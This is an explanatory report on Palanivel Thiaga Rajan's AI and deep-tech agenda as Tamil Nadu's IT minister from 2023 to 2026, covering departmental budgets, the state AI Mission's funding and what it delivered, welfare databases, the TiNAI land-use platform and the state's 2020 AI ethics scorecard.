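# Palanivel Thiaga Rajan's AI and deep-tech agenda as Tamil Nadu's IT minister, 2023 to 2026

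## What did Thiaga Rajan inherit in 2023, and how much could he decide?

Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, widely known as PTR, was Minister for Information Technology and Digital Services in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu from May 2023 to May 2026. His ministry (the IT Department) promoted a state AI programme, a hub for deep-tech startups (companies that build on new scientific or engineering research), and many digital government services. He belonged to the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), the regional party that governed under Chief Minister M. K. Stalin from 2021 until it lost the 2026 election.

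Thiaga Rajan came to the job from the finance ministry, where he had presented three state budgets. According to Palanivel Thiaga Rajan's website, he worked for many years as an international investment banker and in 2017 became founding secretary of the DMK's IT wing. He studied at MIT and won the Madurai Central seat in 2016 and 2021. In 2023, audio clips leaked of a voice, purportedly his, making allegations against Stalin and Stalin's family. He called the clips "entirely fake". The Federal's *Did PTR criticise DMK govt with his remark in TN Assembly?* attributes his transfer to IT to that affair. Thangam Thennarasu got finance in the same reshuffle.

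The last policy note from Thiaga Rajan's predecessor as IT minister, T. Mano Thangaraj, lists much of what Thiaga Rajan inherited. A policy note is the yearly report a department lays before the state Assembly when it asks for its budget. The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Policy Note 2023-2024* (2023) put the state's software exports for 2022-23 at a record Rs 2 lakh crore (2 trillion rupees). The department already had policies on data, data centres and telecom infrastructure, as well as a cyber-security system for government websites and a centre of excellence in emerging technologies. A database of the state's families and a blockchain for official records were under construction. AI and machine learning were already among the e-governance agency's core projects. The first Umagine, a state technology conference, had drawn 19,239 registrations in March 2023.

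The AI Mission, the state's programme for AI in government, skills and startups, also predates him. The order that later funded it, the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Formulation of Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission Document* (2024), traces it to an announcement by "the Hon'ble Minister for Information Technology" in the 2023-24 budget session. The minister then was Thangaraj, whose name is on the policy note for that session. Most of the agenda's vocabulary was therefore in place before May 2023, so Thiaga Rajan's own contribution has to be what he added to it or got built.

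### The agencies

The oldest of his agencies was the Electronics Corporation of Tamil Nadu (ELCOT), a company the state set up in 1977 and wholly owns. It buys computers and other hardware for the government, runs the state data centres, and develops IT parks. By 2023 it had created eight special economic zones for IT firms, on 1,288 acres, at a cost of Rs 844.57 crore. Firms in the Sholinganallur zone in Chennai employed 68,516 people, while those in the 200-acre zone near Tirunelveli, in the far south, employed 110.

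The Tamil Nadu e-Governance Agency (TNeGA) writes the software other departments use, including the electronic file system, the family database, the state's digital maps and the chief minister's dashboard. It also supplies shared services such as identity checks and text messaging, and it would run the AI Mission.

Four smaller bodies have narrower jobs. Tamil Nadu FibreNet Corporation lays optical fibre to the state's 12,525 village councils under a Union government scheme. A cable company sells television connections and runs counters where people apply for public services. The Tamil Virtual Academy teaches Tamil online, keeps a digital library and develops language software. The ICT Academy teaches technology skills to students and college teachers.

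Finally, Thiaga Rajan inherited the Tamil Nadu Technology Hub (iTNT Hub), a Chennai centre for deep-tech startups that the IT Department set up jointly with the Union electronics and IT ministry. The hub barely existed when he arrived, and Thangaraj's 2023 note covered it in one page of the chapter on TNeGA. The 2025-26 note (Government of Tamil Nadu, 2025) gives it a thirteen-page chapter of its own. These page counts are a rough indication of where the department's attention went.

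### From announcement to spending

A minister's promise in the Tamil Nadu Assembly commits no money by itself. The budget year starts with the finance minister's speech. Each department then brings its spending request, called a demand for grant, to the Assembly with a policy note, and its minister reads out new announcements. The Assembly approves the demands and passes an Appropriation Act, and the Finance Department sends a letter telling the other departments how much they have been allocated. In 2024, an election year, a part-year advance covered the first months. The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Budget Estimates (Main) 2024-2025* (2024) shows that the Finance Department's letter went out on 10 July.

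A department still cannot start a scheme until an agency has written a proposal and the department has issued a government order that approves the scheme and sanctions a sum for it. The Finance Department's rules spread spending evenly across the year's four quarters. Any money left unspent on 31 March lapses, and the department surrenders it.

The AI Mission took about a year and a half to follow this route from first announcement to permission to spend. Thangaraj announced it in the spring of 2023, and Thennarasu included it in the budget speech of 19 February 2024. Lokmat Times' *TN to establish Artificial Intelligence Mission for leveraging AI* (2024) covered it as a new initiative. TNeGA submitted its proposal a week after the speech, and the order sanctioning Rs 13.93 crore came on 9 October 2024.

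Some announcements never get that far, or receive much less money than announced. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2026), the national auditor, examined the state's 2024-25 accounts and attributed stalled schemes to unapproved guidelines, works without administrative sanction, and unreleased funds. One housing scheme in another department had an announced outlay of Rs 3,500 crore and received Rs 1,700 crore. An announcement is therefore poor evidence that money was provided. An order is better evidence, but it proves only that spending was permitted.

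### The department's budget

The state budget funds the IT Department under Demand 31. The demand books list amounts in thousands of rupees with Indian comma placement, so an entry of 130,73,95 means Rs 130.74 crore. The table gives the totals in crore.

| Year | Original budget | Provision after additions | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 | – | about 131 | 87.61 |
| 2024-25 | 120.32 | 167.83 | 74.91 |
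| 2025-26 | 130.74 | at least 169.80 | – |
| 2026-27 | 219 (interim) | – | – |

The spending figure for 2023-24 comes from the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Detailed Demand for Grant* for 2025-26. Deducting recoveries and a transfer from the state's innovation fund reduces it to Rs 82.50 crore. The provision for that year is calculated from the auditor's report that Rs 43.63 crore, or 33.24 per cent of the total provision, was unspent.

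For 2025-26 the table adds a supplement of Rs 39.06 crore from the Tamil Nadu Government Gazette's *Tamil Nadu Acts and Ordinances* (2026). The figure for 2026-27 is the outgoing government's interim allocation, reported in DT Next's *TN Interim Budget unveils Rs 48,534 Cr for school education*. The Assembly released about Rs 142 crore of it through a vote on account, which lets a government spend before the full budget passes. The next government replaced the interim budget with a revised one on 5 August 2026, according to Prokerala's *Revised Budget for 2026-27* (2026).

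The IT Department received about Rs 3.50 of every Rs 10,000 the state budgeted in 2024-25, including debt repayment. The Industries Department had Rs 2,924.98 crore, about seventeen times as much. A good part of the IT money was also already committed. In the 2025-26 budget, a single line for the state data centre accounted for Rs 64 crore, almost half the department's total.

The department also failed to spend much of its budget. In 2022-23, the year before Thiaga Rajan arrived, it left 54.8 per cent of its revenue budget unspent. It spent a larger share in his first year, but in 2024-25 it used only Rs 74.91 crore of Rs 167.83 crore, leaving 55.36 per cent unspent. None of the state's other grants had more than half left over that year. The department spent less than its original budget, so it did not need the Rs 47.51 crore the Assembly added during the year.

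The reason is harder to establish. The auditor gives none for this department, and across the whole state the government explained only 25 of the 262 budget lines that required an explanation. Late approvals, failed tenders and money withheld by the Finance Department would all look the same in the accounts, and the minister would be responsible for only some of them.

### "We don't have the authority or funds"

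On 21 April 2025 Pon Jayaseelan, an opposition member from the hill constituency of Gudalur, asked in the Assembly for a small IT park to bring jobs to local young people. Thiaga Rajan turned the request down. He said his department got little money and, unlike IT departments in other states, had only a small share of the IT parks, with the rest under the Industries Department. According to the news agency PTI's report in The Week, *Palanivel Thiaga Rajan says his dept does not have wherewithal*, this had gone on for 20 years. The News Minute's *TN Minister PTR denies request for IT park in Gudalur* reports that he named the TIDEL and Neo TIDEL parks as outside his control and advised Jayaseelan to approach those who had "the skills and budget".

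The Speaker, M. Appavu, told Thiaga Rajan to take such matters up with the chief minister and to give members a more positive answer. D. Jayakumar of the AIADMK, the main opposition party, asked: "If a minister feels powerless, what hope is there for the common man?" The journalist T. Ramakrishnan defended Thiaga Rajan in The Federal for raising "genuine challenges" publicly, and took the outburst as a sign that the DMK had sidelined him since 2023. Thiaga Rajan made a similar complaint at an iTNT Hub event, telling reporters that Tamil Nadu gave its IT sector far less funding than Andhra Pradesh or Karnataka did, according to DT Next's *Overall fund allocation to IT sector low in Tamil Nadu*.

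He was mostly right about IT parks. Putting up buildings takes capital money, and Demand 31 had no capital section in 2024-25 or in the 2025-26 budget then before the Assembly. One appeared only in February 2026, with the Rs 39.06 crore supplement and a further Rs 70.89 crore in the vote on account, when he had about three months left in office. The split with Industries also extended to ELCOT's own land, since one of the two leaseholders in its Coimbatore zone was a TIDEL park.

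Thiaga Rajan also had resources beyond the department's grant, through the company ELCOT. When he took over, it had eight zones, some of them nearly empty, and three office towers finished or under construction in Chennai, Coimbatore and Tiruchirappalli. The towers' estimated total cost was Rs 250 crore, about twice the department's original budget for 2024-25.

The claim about funds is weaker. On 31 March 2025, three weeks before he spoke, his department surrendered Rs 92.91 crore in unspent funds. The money may have been tied to purposes nobody could carry out in time, or it may have come too late to use. Either explanation would fit his complaint that he lacked authority, but the surrender is harder to reconcile with a plain shortage of cash. Still, a small department's allocation can be too low for its plans even if the department cannot spend all of it.

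### What he wanted from AI

Thiaga Rajan said publicly that AI would add to human work, not replace it. In DT Next's *AI will boost, not take away jobs, says TN minister PTR*, he argued that AI systems need people to feed them relevant data, and that jobs in the field would keep increasing. He was speaking after an inauguration for iMerit, which prepares such data, so the argument suited the occasion. It doesn't address how AI would affect other kinds of jobs.

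He was less optimistic when he opened a conference on Tamil computing in February 2024. He expected AI to be a boon to medicine and business but spoke of a fear about its impact on "the society's political economy", according to DT Next's *Tamil will get better with AI, says PTR*. He did not say there what he feared or what a state government might do about it. His practical point was that Tamil had to be made ready for AI, and he said the state was working on it.

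Thiaga Rajan gave his fullest statement of what he wanted the government to do late in his tenure, at a startup summit in Coimbatore on 10 October 2025. The Federal's *Tamil Nadu IT Minister PTR unveils AI roadmap, outlines 3 core principles* lists three principles. The first is that government should use AI itself, in fields such as health, agriculture and sanitation, because the public expects more than officials can otherwise deliver. The second is that the state should build a shared platform of data and processing power to improve dealings between citizens and government. The third is that it should open cleaned, anonymised public data to startups for training and testing their models.

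It was a sensible programme for a minister in his position. The state already owned the data, and cleaning it costs much less than building an IT park. But the health records belong to the Health Department and the crop records to Agriculture. He could not get far with any of the three aims on his own authority, and the speech came seven months before the end of his term.

### Defeat and handover

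The DMK lost the 2026 election to the Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), whose leader, C. Joseph Vijay, became chief minister. Thiaga Rajan also lost his own seat, Madurai Central, to the TVK's Madhar Badhurudeen. The Election Commission of India's *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026) reports 63,414 votes for Badhurudeen and 44,286 for Thiaga Rajan in the count of 4 May, a margin of 19,128.

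Two weeks later he published a four-page note, which The News Minute reported. He attributed the result to anti-incumbency, because the DMK and its allies had won the seat five times in a row. He wrote that he had meant to leave electoral politics after ten years but had stood again because he "could not close out many of the initiatives and projects" he had started. He urged the new government to use its clean slate for bold reform of the administration and not to give in to "inertia".

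Thiaga Rajan's successor was R. Kumar, a civil engineer who had founded a precast concrete business and sat for Velachery, a Chennai constituency. The Week's *After Kerala, Tamil Nadu also gets minister of AI* explains that the TVK had promised an AI ministry in its manifesto and created one by adding AI to the existing IT portfolio, shortly after neighbouring Kerala had created India's first. By August 2026, when Deccan Chronicle's *TN Pushes AI, Digital Governance And High-Speed Connectivity* (2026) covered his first policy note, Kumar was Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Information Technology and Digital Services. He would still have to work through ELCOT, TNeGA, the ICT Academy and the iTNT Hub.

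## What was the Tamil Nadu AI Mission paid to do, and what did it deliver?

The AI Mission grew out of two announcements with different aims. In 2023 Thangaraj promised AI for the government's own use. TNeGA would run the mission with the iTNT Hub and work with companies, universities and startups to improve digital services. Funding would come from TNeGA's own funds and from innovation funds the state had already sanctioned for AI, so the plan needed no new budget money. In his 2024 budget speech, Thennarasu focused mostly on rules for AI, saying the mission would develop guidelines for its use in education, employment, industry, research and medicine, with help from professors, electronics executives and other experts.

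There was little public sign of progress for several months after TNeGA submitted its proposal. The AI pages of the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Policy Note 2024-2025* (2024), which include figures from as late as June, cover four tools TNeGA already had but don't mention the mission. The Government of Tamil Nadu's *G.O.(Ms).No.25* (2024) approved the proposal that October and spread the Rs 13.93 crore over two years. The chief minister was to chair the mission and review its work. TNeGA was to carry out the mission with support from ELCOT, the iTNT Hub and the ICT Academy.

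The plan attached to the order includes both promises among its eight objectives and aims to make Tamil Nadu one of the leading AI hubs within five years. The budget mostly funds the first promise. It covers servers, staff, software and events but has no line for writing guidelines, although the staff may have been expected to write them. A month after the order, Lokmat Times' *Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission to focus on research, developing AI-driven governance* (2024) described the mission's main work as research and AI tools for government.

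### Who was to pay

| Component | Rs crore | What it would buy | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 3.20 | Two servers, storage, a software licence and a laboratory | iTNT Hub |
| Staff | 1.93 | A new management unit and higher pay for TNeGA's developers | State |
| Outsourced software | 8.00 | Four projects by outside developers | State, through ELCOT |
| Promotion | 0.80 | A conference, two workshops, a hackathon, lectures and training | ELCOT 0.40, ICT Academy 0.25, iTNT Hub 0.15 |
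| Total | 13.93 | | |

The state's share was Rs 9.93 crore. The iTNT Hub would contribute Rs 3.35 crore, ELCOT Rs 0.40 crore and the ICT Academy Rs 0.25 crore from their own funds, so about Rs 4 crore of the headline figure was money the department's agencies already had.

TNeGA's governing council had to approve each project funded from the Rs 8 crore for software. ELCOT would then provide the initial funding, and the government would repay ELCOT after the project was complete. Until a project was completed, the state was committed to only Rs 1.93 crore, all of it for salaries.

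This arrangement protected the treasury from paying for unfinished software. It also left ELCOT to bear the cost of any project that ran late or failed, which may have made the company cautious. Rs 13.93 crore was the maximum that could be spent.

The ceiling was low for a state of Tamil Nadu's size. Anirudh TR (2024), in *Tamil Nadu Budget Analysis 2024-25*, puts the state's estimated spending for the year at about Rs 4.13 lakh crore, excluding debt repayment. The mission's average of just under Rs 7 crore a year is about 0.0017% of that.

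### Two chips, eight developers and a laboratory

The plan called for two servers, each with a single Nvidia H100, a high-end chip for training and running AI models. The budget was Rs 80 lakh before tax for the two servers and Rs 1 crore for storage, which was more than for the servers. Another Rs 35 lakh was for "data analytics software" meant to handle forecasting, data mining and dashboards, but the product the plan specifies, MySQL Enterprise Edition, is a database.

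In January 2025 the Union government announced a shared national pool of more than 18,000 AI chips. KPMG's *Artificial intelligence for Bharat* (2026) puts the number deployed in India by early 2026 at more than 38,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since the state wanted its servers for a much smaller job. Two H100s can run image-recognition tools, or a modest language model for a few government offices. They are far too few to train a large language model from scratch, but the plan didn't propose that.

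The bigger difficulty is that TNeGA wanted to use the same two machines to host its finished applications and to serve researchers, startups and students. Because giving outsiders flexible access at ELCOT might be difficult, the plan allowed the equipment to be moved to a small data centre at TNeGA or the iTNT Hub if necessary. It also allowed some use of commercial cloud services.

The planned staff was also small. A new three-member management unit, made up of a product manager, a data analyst and a business analyst, would collect data from other departments, prepare it for use, and keep projects moving. TNeGA's in-house AI team would do the programming. The plan lists eight posts for that team, ranging from a solution architect paid up to Rs 3 lakh a month to three junior developers paid up to Rs 50,000 each.

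TNeGA had recruited the existing developers under an order of March 2023, before Thiaga Rajan became minister. The mission raised the team's annual pay budget by 47 per cent, from Rs 77.4 lakh to Rs 1.14 crore. According to the plan, people with AI skills were scarce, so the increase may have been one of its more useful items.

The laboratory was to occupy at least 3,000 square feet at the iTNT Hub, with ten computers, two system administrators and an experienced AI specialist in charge. Companies, academics and inventors would meet there to design and build applications. Chronicle India's *Tamil Nadu’s AI Mission* described a planned centre of excellence with an AI laboratory around the end of 2024, which was probably the same project.

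### The twelve planned uses

TNeGA listed twelve applications and planned to try the simple ones in the first year and the complex ones in the second. Each would start as a proof of concept, a small version to test whether the idea worked, and TNeGA would turn the successful ones into full applications.

| Type | Planned use | Delivery known by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Chatbot that follows fixed rules | None |
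| Language | Conversational chatbot, intended for a farming app | None |
| Language | Chatbot that takes spoken questions | None |
| Language | Matching names that sound alike | Similar tool, older than the order |
| Images | Pest detection from crop photographs | Pilot for two crops |
| Images | Counting vehicles | None |
| Images | Detecting changes in land use by satellite | Related state platform, no known link to the mission |
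| Forecasting | Electricity demand | None |
| Forecasting | Groundwater demand and supply | None |
| Records | Crime analysis | None |
| Records | Analysis of subsidised food sales | None |
| Records | Finding likely beneficiaries of welfare schemes | Data matching, begun before the order |

The best evidence of delivery is for pest detection. According to AI Spectrum India's *TNeGA deploys AI-powered pest and disease detection system*, TNeGA piloted a phone app that recognises three types of pest and disease problem in paddy and maize. The app was trained on photographs from farms in 33 districts and gives farmers advice in their own language. This is the working pilot that the plan called for at this stage, but it is unclear whether the mission paid for it.

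TNeGA already had an AI name-matching tool by mid-2024, so the mission did not create it, though it could have improved it. The tool scored how closely two names matched. Indian names have many spellings, especially when officials convert them between Tamil and English, and a mismatch can make one person look like two in welfare records. The mission did not start the welfare work either. Before the order, TNeGA's data team was already picking out eligible people for several schemes, mostly by comparing government databases.

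The OECD's *TiNAI (Tamil Nadu Land Use Information System)* (2026) describes a state land-use platform that uses AI to analyse maps and other data for planners. Its scope is broader than spotting changes in satellite images, and it may have come from a separate programme.

The farming chatbots probably never reached the public under the mission. In August 2026, the next government's farm budget set aside Rs 2 crore for an AI phone service to answer farmers' spoken questions about farming, market prices and welfare schemes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Agri budget govt bets on AI machine learning to help farmers*. The government would have had less reason to fund this as something new if a voice chatbot from the mission were already in use.

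TNeGA rated all five forecasting and records projects (electricity, groundwater, crime, food sales and welfare) as complex, and it wanted startups or research institutions to develop complex projects. But the Rs 8 crore covered two language projects and two image projects, at Rs 1 crore to Rs 3 crore each, and the budget included no outside contracts for the other five. Nearly half the draft list therefore had no obvious developer, though TNeGA could change its priorities after the workshops.

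The tender rules may also have caused problems. TNeGA intended to judge bidders partly on their record of completed AI projects and the projects' size. That is a reasonable way to avoid a bad contractor, but it is less suited to bringing in young startups, which the mission also wanted to do.

### Signs of activity

Six months after the order, TNeGA had little to report. The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Policy Note 2025-2026* (2025) confirms the mission's approval, then repeats the plan's objectives almost word for word. It says TNeGA "will interact" with departments to find uses for AI, although TNeGA already had a list of twelve uses. The section lists no spending figures, finished prototypes or purchases. Six months isn't long for a government technology project, but TNeGA had scheduled the simple applications for the first year.

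Thiaga Rajan reported more progress in his October 2025 speech in Coimbatore. Dinamalar's *TN to deepen AI integration in governance, says Minister Palanivel Thiagarajan* (2025) reports that 272 officials from 55 departments had attended AI workshops, and that several departments were setting up "AI competency centres". The mission's plan included workshops, so this is the clearest match between a promise in the order and a result the minister reported. About five officials per department attended, which is enough to collect ideas but hardly enough to train a workforce.

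He also listed AI tools, but some are weaker evidence for the mission because they predate its funding. By mid-2024, e-Paarvai, an app that checks photographs of eyes for cataracts, had identified 20,000 patients for referral to district hospitals, and TNeGA was using facial recognition to record the attendance of about 7,000 government staff. Name matching also predated the funding, as did a tool that checked photographs of the mouth for leucoplakia, white patches that can precede cancer.

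These were real products, some with many users, which suggests that TNeGA's small AI team could build useful things without a mission. Thiaga Rajan's department deserves some credit for maintaining them, but it would be a mistake to count them as results of the Rs 13.93 crore. The speech also mentioned pest monitoring and Tamil-English translation, but their timing and funding are less clear.

### AI in the later budgets

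The mission was only a small part of the DMK government's later budgets. In March 2025 Thennarasu used AI mainly to argue for equipping and training young people. The South First's *Finance Minister Thangam Thenarasu to present the budget for 2025-26* (2025) reports that he cited AI's "profound impact" when he announced Rs 2,000 crore for student laptops and desktops. That is more than 140 times the mission's two-year budget. The computers may well have done more than the mission to give people access to AI tools, but they were a mass welfare programme and would have been popular without AI.

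The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Highlights for Budget Estimates 2025-26* (2025) lists two items under information technology, neither of them for the AI Mission: a Rs 50 crore centre for animation, gaming and related media, and Rs 10 crore in vouchers to help startups pay for data-centre services. Under higher education, government engineering colleges were to start degree courses in AI, cyber security and robotics. The semiconductor programme, listed under industries, was much larger, at an estimated Rs 500 crore over five years.

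The interim budget of 17 February 2026 contained no sweeping new programmes, according to Zee Business' *Tamil Nadu interim budget 2026-27* (2026). That was normal for a government about to face an election, but it meant Thiaga Rajan left office without a larger successor to the two-year plan.

After the election, the new government's August budget included AI courses and office tools. The News Minute's *TN Budget 2026* (2026) reports that 50 government industrial training institutes would add a course in AI and machine learning over five years, for around 24,000 students. Government employees would get speech-to-text software and AI agents, which are programs that can carry out tasks in several steps.

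### A company for the mission, and another for business

Vijay's government kept the AI Mission and greatly expanded its goals. In May 2026 the department's secretary, Pradeep Yadav, described plans for AI tools and datasets in Tamil. Shivakumar (2026), in *Excl*, reported that the state was exploring large language models built for Tamil, investing more in AI chips and seeking partnerships with universities abroad. Building such models would take far more computing power than the original plan allowed for.

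The policy note for 2026-27 proposed splitting the work between two companies. The AI Mission would become a non-profit company under Section 8 of India's Companies Act. DT Next reports that the Mission would handle AI governance, the Tamil language model, datasets, training and research partnerships. It would also manage laboratories, high-performance computers and a proposed quantum communication corridor. Its scope would expand beyond AI to quantum technology, animation and gaming, deep tech and other emerging fields.

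The second company, Tamil Nadu AI Vision, would be a commercial business owned by the government. It could sell computing services, take on AI projects through leases or concessions, and buy stakes in the companies running them. State agencies would keep ownership of the land and could lease it to the company for long periods. The government would award concessions by open competition.

There is a good case for this arrangement. Thiaga Rajan's version was a programme inside TNeGA that depended on four agencies' budgets and on ELCOT paying first. A company with its own accounts could sign contracts and hire people more directly, and its spending would be easier to track. But the government would be setting the rules for AI through one company while investing in AI projects through the other, and it would need to keep those roles separate. The wider scope is another risk, because the first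 mission struggled to show results from twelve applications and its replacement would also cover quantum networks and animation.

According to Deccan Chronicle, the policy note proposed that ELCOT set up a Tamil Nadu AI Centre of Excellence. TNeGA would join the wider effort, along with the state's industrial development corporation and IIT Madras, a leading engineering institute in Chennai. Other centres already existed or had been proposed. TNeGA had one for emerging technologies before Thiaga Rajan took over, the 2024 plan added the laboratory at the iTNT Hub, and he had spoken of competency centres across the departments.

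The mission's original two years, counted from the order, ended on 9 October 2026. The order required TNeGA's chief executive to send the government periodic progress reports, but none appears to be public. There also seems to be no published account of how much the agencies spent, whether they bought the two servers, or whether any outside developer won a contract. The work may have started late. If TNeGA hired the management unit in mid-2025, for example, the unit's 24 months of funding would last until mid-2027.

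## What did the state's e-governance and electronics agencies build?

TNeGA's AI tools needed detailed records. Finding families who are missing out on a pension requires data on who lives in each household and what benefits they already receive, and advising farmers requires data on what they grow and where. TNeGA was building such databases before the AI Mission existed, and they reached far more people than the mission did.

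### The State Family Database

Tamil Nadu's departments keep separate lists of the people they deal with, such as ration-card holders, pensioners and students. The State Family Database links these lists so that officials can see a household's details and benefits in one place. The idea predates Thiaga Rajan's term. Inc42's *Blockchain This Week* mentioned the database in its coverage of policies the state released in 2020. TNeGA was still creating it in mid-2024. By spring 2025 it had linked 38 datasets, according to the Government of Tamil Nadu's policy note for 2025-26.

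A search starts with a ration card number, which identifies a family, or a number from Aadhaar, India's national ID system, which identifies one person. The database returns the person's basic details, the other members of the family, and the schemes they already use. Software would then compare those details with the rules of other schemes and list the ones the family could claim. Residents were to run this check themselves on a website called the Makkal Portal. Officials would use the same records whenever someone applied for a benefit.

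TNeGA's data-checking team had already used a similar method on a smaller scale. The Tamil Pudhalvan scheme pays Rs 1,000 a month to young men in higher education who studied in Tamil from class 6 to 12 at a government or government-aided school. The team compared school, examination and college records and found 3.5 lakh likely recipients. By March 2025 the scheme had paid about 4.17 lakh students. Students the software ruled out could appeal.

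Work on the family database had progressed less. By spring 2025, TNeGA had developed the Makkal Portal but had not released it. Four services, including the government's application counters and a welfare board for informal workers, had only tested their links to the data.

That October, Thiaga Rajan said the state had processed more than 80 crore (800 million) records and had cleaned and linked data from 370 of its 530 benefit schemes, according to DT Next's *Tamil Nadu to launch AI open data platform for startups, says PTR* (2025). The article gives the number of people in the unified database as about 4.4 million, which looks too low because the state's benefit platform alone had already paid more than three times as many. The minister may have meant 4.4 crore (44 million).

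### Benefits and farm records

The benefit platform sends welfare money straight to people's bank accounts. It first checks each person's Aadhaar number and name, and whether they have linked a bank account. The department in charge then approves the payments. Between 2024 and spring 2025 the platform transferred Rs 16,429 crore to 1.43 crore people under 13 schemes.

Most of those people probably came from one scheme, the DMK government's cash payment for women, which had 1.14 crore recipients, so the totals mainly reflect the size of the state's welfare programme. TNeGA's contribution is clearer in the payment success rate, which was 99.13 per cent after the agency had checked the women's bank accounts.

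The farm registry, GRAINS (Grower Online Registration of Agricultural Input System), combines records of farmers and the land they hold with village maps and records of the crop on each plot. The state announced it in 2022-23 and put it into use in Thiaga Rajan's first year. It covers 17,164 villages and 4.06 crore plots. Surveyors recorded crops on 72 lakh plots in the 2024 monsoon season and on 3.85 crore the following winter, about 95 per cent of the total. Several departments use the registry, as does an arm of India's central bank that works on instant farm loans.

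All three systems are mostly ordinary software that stores records, matches them and applies fixed rules. The policy note describes the checks for student payments as "predictive analytics", but checking whether a student attended a government school only requires looking up a record. AI may help with parts of the work. TNeGA's name-matching tool could compare names across lists, and in October 2025 Thiaga Rajan mentioned AI models that check crop data, possibly for GRAINS. Fixed rules are probably better for deciding who gets money, because an official can tell a rejected applicant which rule they failed.

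TNeGA's other services also grew without much AI. The application counters offered 410 services by March 2025, up from 273 in 2022-23. Government offices had created 45 lakh electronic files by then and almost 66 lakh by August 2026. A single login for government software, which the department announced in 2023-24, worked with nine applications about a year later. The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Demand 31 Information Technology and Digital Services* (2025) allotted the Directorate of e-Governance, TNeGA's sister body, Rs 43.80 crore for 2025-26, about a third of the department's budget.

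### The AI Open Data Platform

In October 2025, Thiaga Rajan said the state would soon launch the AI Open Data Platform, which would open government data to startups. He argued that startups "can't get such huge data anywhere else". The state would first remove identifying details, and he promised that nobody would be able to identify a person or household. DT Next does not report how the state would remove these details.

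The state had been promising something similar for five years. The *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* (Government of Tamil Nadu, 2020) encouraged every department to publish datasets and planned a task force to identify which were safe to release. The Government of Tamil Nadu (2024) again listed data sharing as an aim when it approved the AI Mission.

It is unclear whether the platform ever opened. Deccan Chronicle's summary of the next government's policy note mentions help with startups' server costs but no data platform. This is only weak evidence that it didn't open, since a newspaper summary leaves a lot out.

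The privacy assurance would have been hard to keep, because deleting names and Aadhaar numbers doesn't make household records anonymous. Suppose a record shows a family of six in a particular village, with twin daughters at college, a grandmother on a widow's pension and a small plot of maize. Few villages will have two such families. A neighbour could recognise the family and learn from the same record that the father receives a disability grant.

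Each dataset TNeGA adds makes a household easier to identify. TNeGA could make ages and locations less precise, or publish only district totals, but startups would then have less detailed data to train on. Crop and map data carry less of this risk if TNeGA leaves out the owners, so starting with them would have been safer.

### From land-use plan to TiNAI

One data project from these years produced a working AI platform, though another part of the government led it. In July 2024 the state announced a Land Use Information System. The State Planning Commission's Tamil Nadu State Land Use Research Board was to set it up with TNeGA's help.

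The Tamil Nadu State Planning Commission sought a contractor the following March. Its *Request for Proposal (RFP) to undertake a Web Platform Development* (2025) asked for nine sets of maps and analysis tools, with predictive models where possible, and allowed eight months for the work. Bidding closed on 21 April 2025. The deputy chief minister launched the platform on 22 December under the name TiNAI, according to the Tamil Nadu State Land Use Research Board's *Focus Areas*.

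TiNAI is mostly a collection of maps. The Tamil Nadu State Land Use Research Board's *TiNAI* describes maps of land use from 2005 to 2024, groundwater quality, landslide risk and projected urban growth, among many others. The platform also generates short explanations of its charts and has an AI chatbot that answers questions from the underlying data. According to the OECD entry of July 2026, the state has begun using TiNAI to help allocate money and find places that could bring in revenue, but the entry gives no example of a decision that changed as a result.

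TiNAI is the system that the planning commission put out to tender, but it is less clear whether it is also the "Land Use Information System" in the IT Department's 2025-26 policy note. The Land Use Information System was for urban areas and would combine plot boundaries with zoning rules and property details. TiNAI covers the whole state, and its urban section shows growth, heat, water bodies and public transport, with no mention of zoning or property records.

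They were probably two overlapping projects. TNeGA was involved in both, so the urban system may have begun as its share of the larger one. Either way, TiNAI is not good evidence that the IT Department delivered the urban tool it had proposed, and Thiaga Rajan can claim only part of the credit for TiNAI.

### Rules for government AI

Tamil Nadu had a policy for its own use of AI before Thiaga Rajan became IT minister. Chief Minister Edappadi K. Palaniswami, of the rival AIADMK, unveiled it in 2020, and IndiaAI (2020) described Tamil Nadu as the first Indian state with its own AI policy. The policy applies to state departments, state-controlled companies and bodies that receive state aid.

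The first of the policy's two parts, TAM-DEF, lists six problems for officials to consider before they release an AI system to the public: transparency and audit, accountability, misuse, the digital divide, ethics, and fairness. It says that suppliers should be able to explain a system's decisions to users, and that agencies need a record of those decisions in case of a dispute. The policy is vaguer about accountability. It acknowledges that responsibility is hard to assign when a machine acts on its own, but doesn't say who should bear it.

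The second part, DEEP-MAX, turns these concerns into a scorecard with seven criteria.

| Letter | Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| D | Diversity | Did the training cover different groups, languages and accents? |
| E | Equity and fairness | Does the system treat everyone fairly? |
| E | Ethics | Does it respect people's dignity? |
| P | Privacy | Does it protect personal data? |
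| M | Misuse protection | Does the design discourage misuse? |
| A | Audit and transparency | Can someone check how it reached a decision? |
| X | Cross-geography and society | Does it work in different places and for disadvantaged groups? |

A department that wants to buy an AI system should first consult TNeGA. Assessors then give the system a 1 for each criterion it meets and a 0 for each it fails, skipping any that don't matter. The policy gives the example of a tool for identifying pests, for which a diversity score matters little. The last criterion would still be important for TNeGA's pest app, because an app that works in one district may do badly in another. Departments should repeat the scoring at least every six months, since a system can change as it learns. A committee under the chief secretary, the state's top civil servant, was to monitor the process.

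The checklist is reasonable, but it is a crude test because a slightly unfair system and a grossly unfair one both get a 0, and the policy leaves the government to decide what counts as a pass. TNeGA planned to replace the ones and zeros with scores out of ten, based on standard test data. It also planned to publish the results on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, once the state's blockchain platform was running.

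There is little sign that the department used the scorecard under Thiaga Rajan, although it had systems to score. By October 2025, he said, 15 AI projects had reached the pilot stage, and some departments already used facial recognition to record attendance. But the AI section of the 2025-26 policy note doesn't mention TAM-DEF or DEEP-MAX, and it lists ethical guidelines as something the AI Mission would establish. The state's blockchain platform already held millions of certificates and property documents, but TNeGA's planned additions to it did not include AI scores. Officials may still have scored some systems internally.

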